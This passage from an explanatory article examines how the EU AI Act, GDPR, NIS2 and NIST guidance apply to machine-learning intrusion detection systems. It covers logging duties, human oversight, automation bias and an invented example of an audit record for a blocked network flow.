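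Even where the high-risk duties cover an IDS, they don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant deadline must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining a detector every day, as in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, would ever count as a significant design change.

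### What the Act would require

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Which fields to record |
| 14 | People can interpret, override and stop the system | Which kind of explanation, if any |
| 15 | The system resists attacks, including adversarial examples | How much resistance is enough |
| 26 | The organisation using it assigns competent overseers and keeps logs for at least six months | How much longer to keep them |
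| 86 | Affected people can obtain an explanation of certain decisions | How much detail to give |

Article 12 sets a minimum list of log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so an IDS operator would have to work out which events matter for identifying risks and monitoring the system.

Article 15 treats ordinary errors and faults separately from deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs, such as a change in the data, from adversarial ones. A detector might handle traffic from a new backup program correctly and still miss traffic crafted to evade it. The article requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but it specifies no attack, perturbation budget or maximum success rate. The Commission is to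 encourage benchmarks. If those benchmarks consisted of FGSM and PGD on feature rows, a supplier could comply with good scores that were a poor measure of how well its detector handles traffic an intruder can send.

The Omnibus also connects Article 15 with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. An IDS that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so one declaration of conformity can serve both laws if it covers those requirements.

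Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers interpret a system's output and stay aware of automation bias. These aims can conflict. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the chat users had more help with interpretation but accepted more wrong verdicts. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. An IDS supplier designs the screen and can warn analysts about over-reliance, but the warning won't do much if the customer sets a workload that leaves them 30 seconds per alert.

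Article 26 would also require an employer to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The employer would have to suspend use of the system if there was reason to think that using it as instructed might put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

The right in Article 86 is probably the least useful here, though it sounds the most relevant. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. But it excludes critical infrastructure, so it doesn't apply to an IDS that is high-risk only because it protects a power station. It might apply to the insider-threat tool. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one like it, and AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when the EU's data-protection law gives no right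 to an explanation.

The pre-Omnibus text of Article 86 sets a start date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see how anyone could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### Data protection and incident reports

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to much of what an IDS does, because network addresses and traffic records often relate to identifiable people. Recital 49 treats network security as a legitimate interest that can justify processing such data to the extent strictly necessary and proportionate. An operator can rely on this reasoning to monitor traffic, but the recital doesn't settle whether software may act on the results without human involvement.

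Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law, but not for legitimate interests. Dropping a connection for a minute is unlikely to have a significant enough effect, but closing someone's only account for a week may. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

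Adding an analyst who approves everything may not take a system outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a security company's score might also be an automated decision if its customer nearly always blocks whatever is scored as malicious.

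In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another credit case, the court ruled on what information people can demand about such decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used in terms the person can understand, and a formula is not enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which an intruder could use to evade detection. However, the court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This kind of tiered access would also suit security secrets, although the case didn't concern them.

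The NIS2 Directive (2022), which member states implement through national laws, requires organisations to report significant security incidents. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, along with some smaller ones. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, including whether it suspects a malicious act. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and any available technical traces of the intrusion. A final report is due within a month of that notification and must cover the likely root cause. The directive also requires senior management to approve and oversee security measures, and managers can be held liable if the organisation breaks these rules. It therefore comes closer than the AI Act to naming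 a person responsible for an ordinary IDS.

None of these reports requires an explanation of the detector. Logs could identify the root cause of an intrusion if they still exist, but SHAP values wouldn't. The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an intrusion, so a successful evasion attack delays them. If the company discovers the intrusion after 200 days and has kept its logs for only six months, it no longer has records of the first flows.

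NIST's documents on these subjects are voluntary guidance. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends that a system give reasons for its outputs, that recipients be able to understand those reasons, and that the reasons correctly reflect how the system works. The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The three-feature detector does not meet this principle, since it scores any three numbers, including a row that no traffic could produce. The second and third principles can conflict, since SHAP values may describe the detector correctly but mean nothing to the employee whose laptop it blocked. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, sets no minimum level of resistance for detectors.

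### A record for one blocked flow

The record below is an invented one for the malicious flow in the first section's example.

| Entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 02:14, laptop 17 to an outside server, TCP | Which connection did the IDS block? |
| Packets | Stored copy and its hash | What did the laptop actually send? |
| Measurements | 22 MB outbound, with packet rate and duration | What did the software measure? |
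| Scaling | Version 12; outbound bytes have mean 4 MB, standard deviation 15 MB | How did the measurements become inputs? |
| Model input | (1.2, 0.8, 0.4) | What did the detector receive? |
| Model | Version 31, with its commitment | Which rule did the detector apply? |
| Score and threshold | 0.8 and 0 | Why did the flow count as malicious? |
| Attribution | SHAP, features treated as independent, reference (0, 0, 0); values 1.8, 0.8, 0.2 | Which features raised the score, and compared with what? |
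| Action | Laptop's outbound traffic blocked for one hour under policy 4, which the head of security approved | What did the IDS do, and on whose authority? |
| Reviewer | A. Novak, 02:31; judged it malicious before and after seeing the SHAP values | Who checked the decision, and did the explanation change it? |
| Outcome | 09:05, theft confirmed | Was the decision right? |

Engineers could easily overlook the scaling entry. Suppose that a new backup program later doubles the standard deviation of outbound bytes to 30 MB, and the software updates its scaling. The same 22 MB now becomes 0.6 instead of 1.2, and the score falls to

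$$1.5(0.6) + 1.0(0.8) + 0.5(0.4) - 2 = -0.1$$

An auditor who reran the stored packets through model version 31 with the new scaling would conclude that the IDS had no reason to block the flow. The operator should therefore include the scaling in the commitment along with the model.

The reviewer entry goes beyond what many logs contain. *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, recommends logging inputs, outputs, times and users' changes, and defining who may read the logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions aren't enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects an organisation chart as evidence of oversight and asks for the reviewer's name and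 authority, and the route for escalating a problem. In the example, Novak's first judgement matters most, because a record of only the final one wouldn't show whether Novak had checked the traffic or merely agreed with the SHAP values.

Flows that the IDS lets through need a shorter record with the time, addresses, input, score and versions. Storing 40 features as four-byte numbers for a million flows a day takes 160 MB daily, or about 29 GB over six months. Keeping every packet, at an average of 50 kB per flow, would take 50 GB a day, or about 9 TB over six months, so an operator may keep packets for only a few days.

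If the intruder had sent the altered flow instead, the short record would contain (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), a score of −0.1 and no action. Investigators who learned of the theft four months later could find that record, load model version 31 and compute the SHAP values. Without the packets, they probably couldn't tell whether the intruder had disguised the transfer or simply sent the files slowly.
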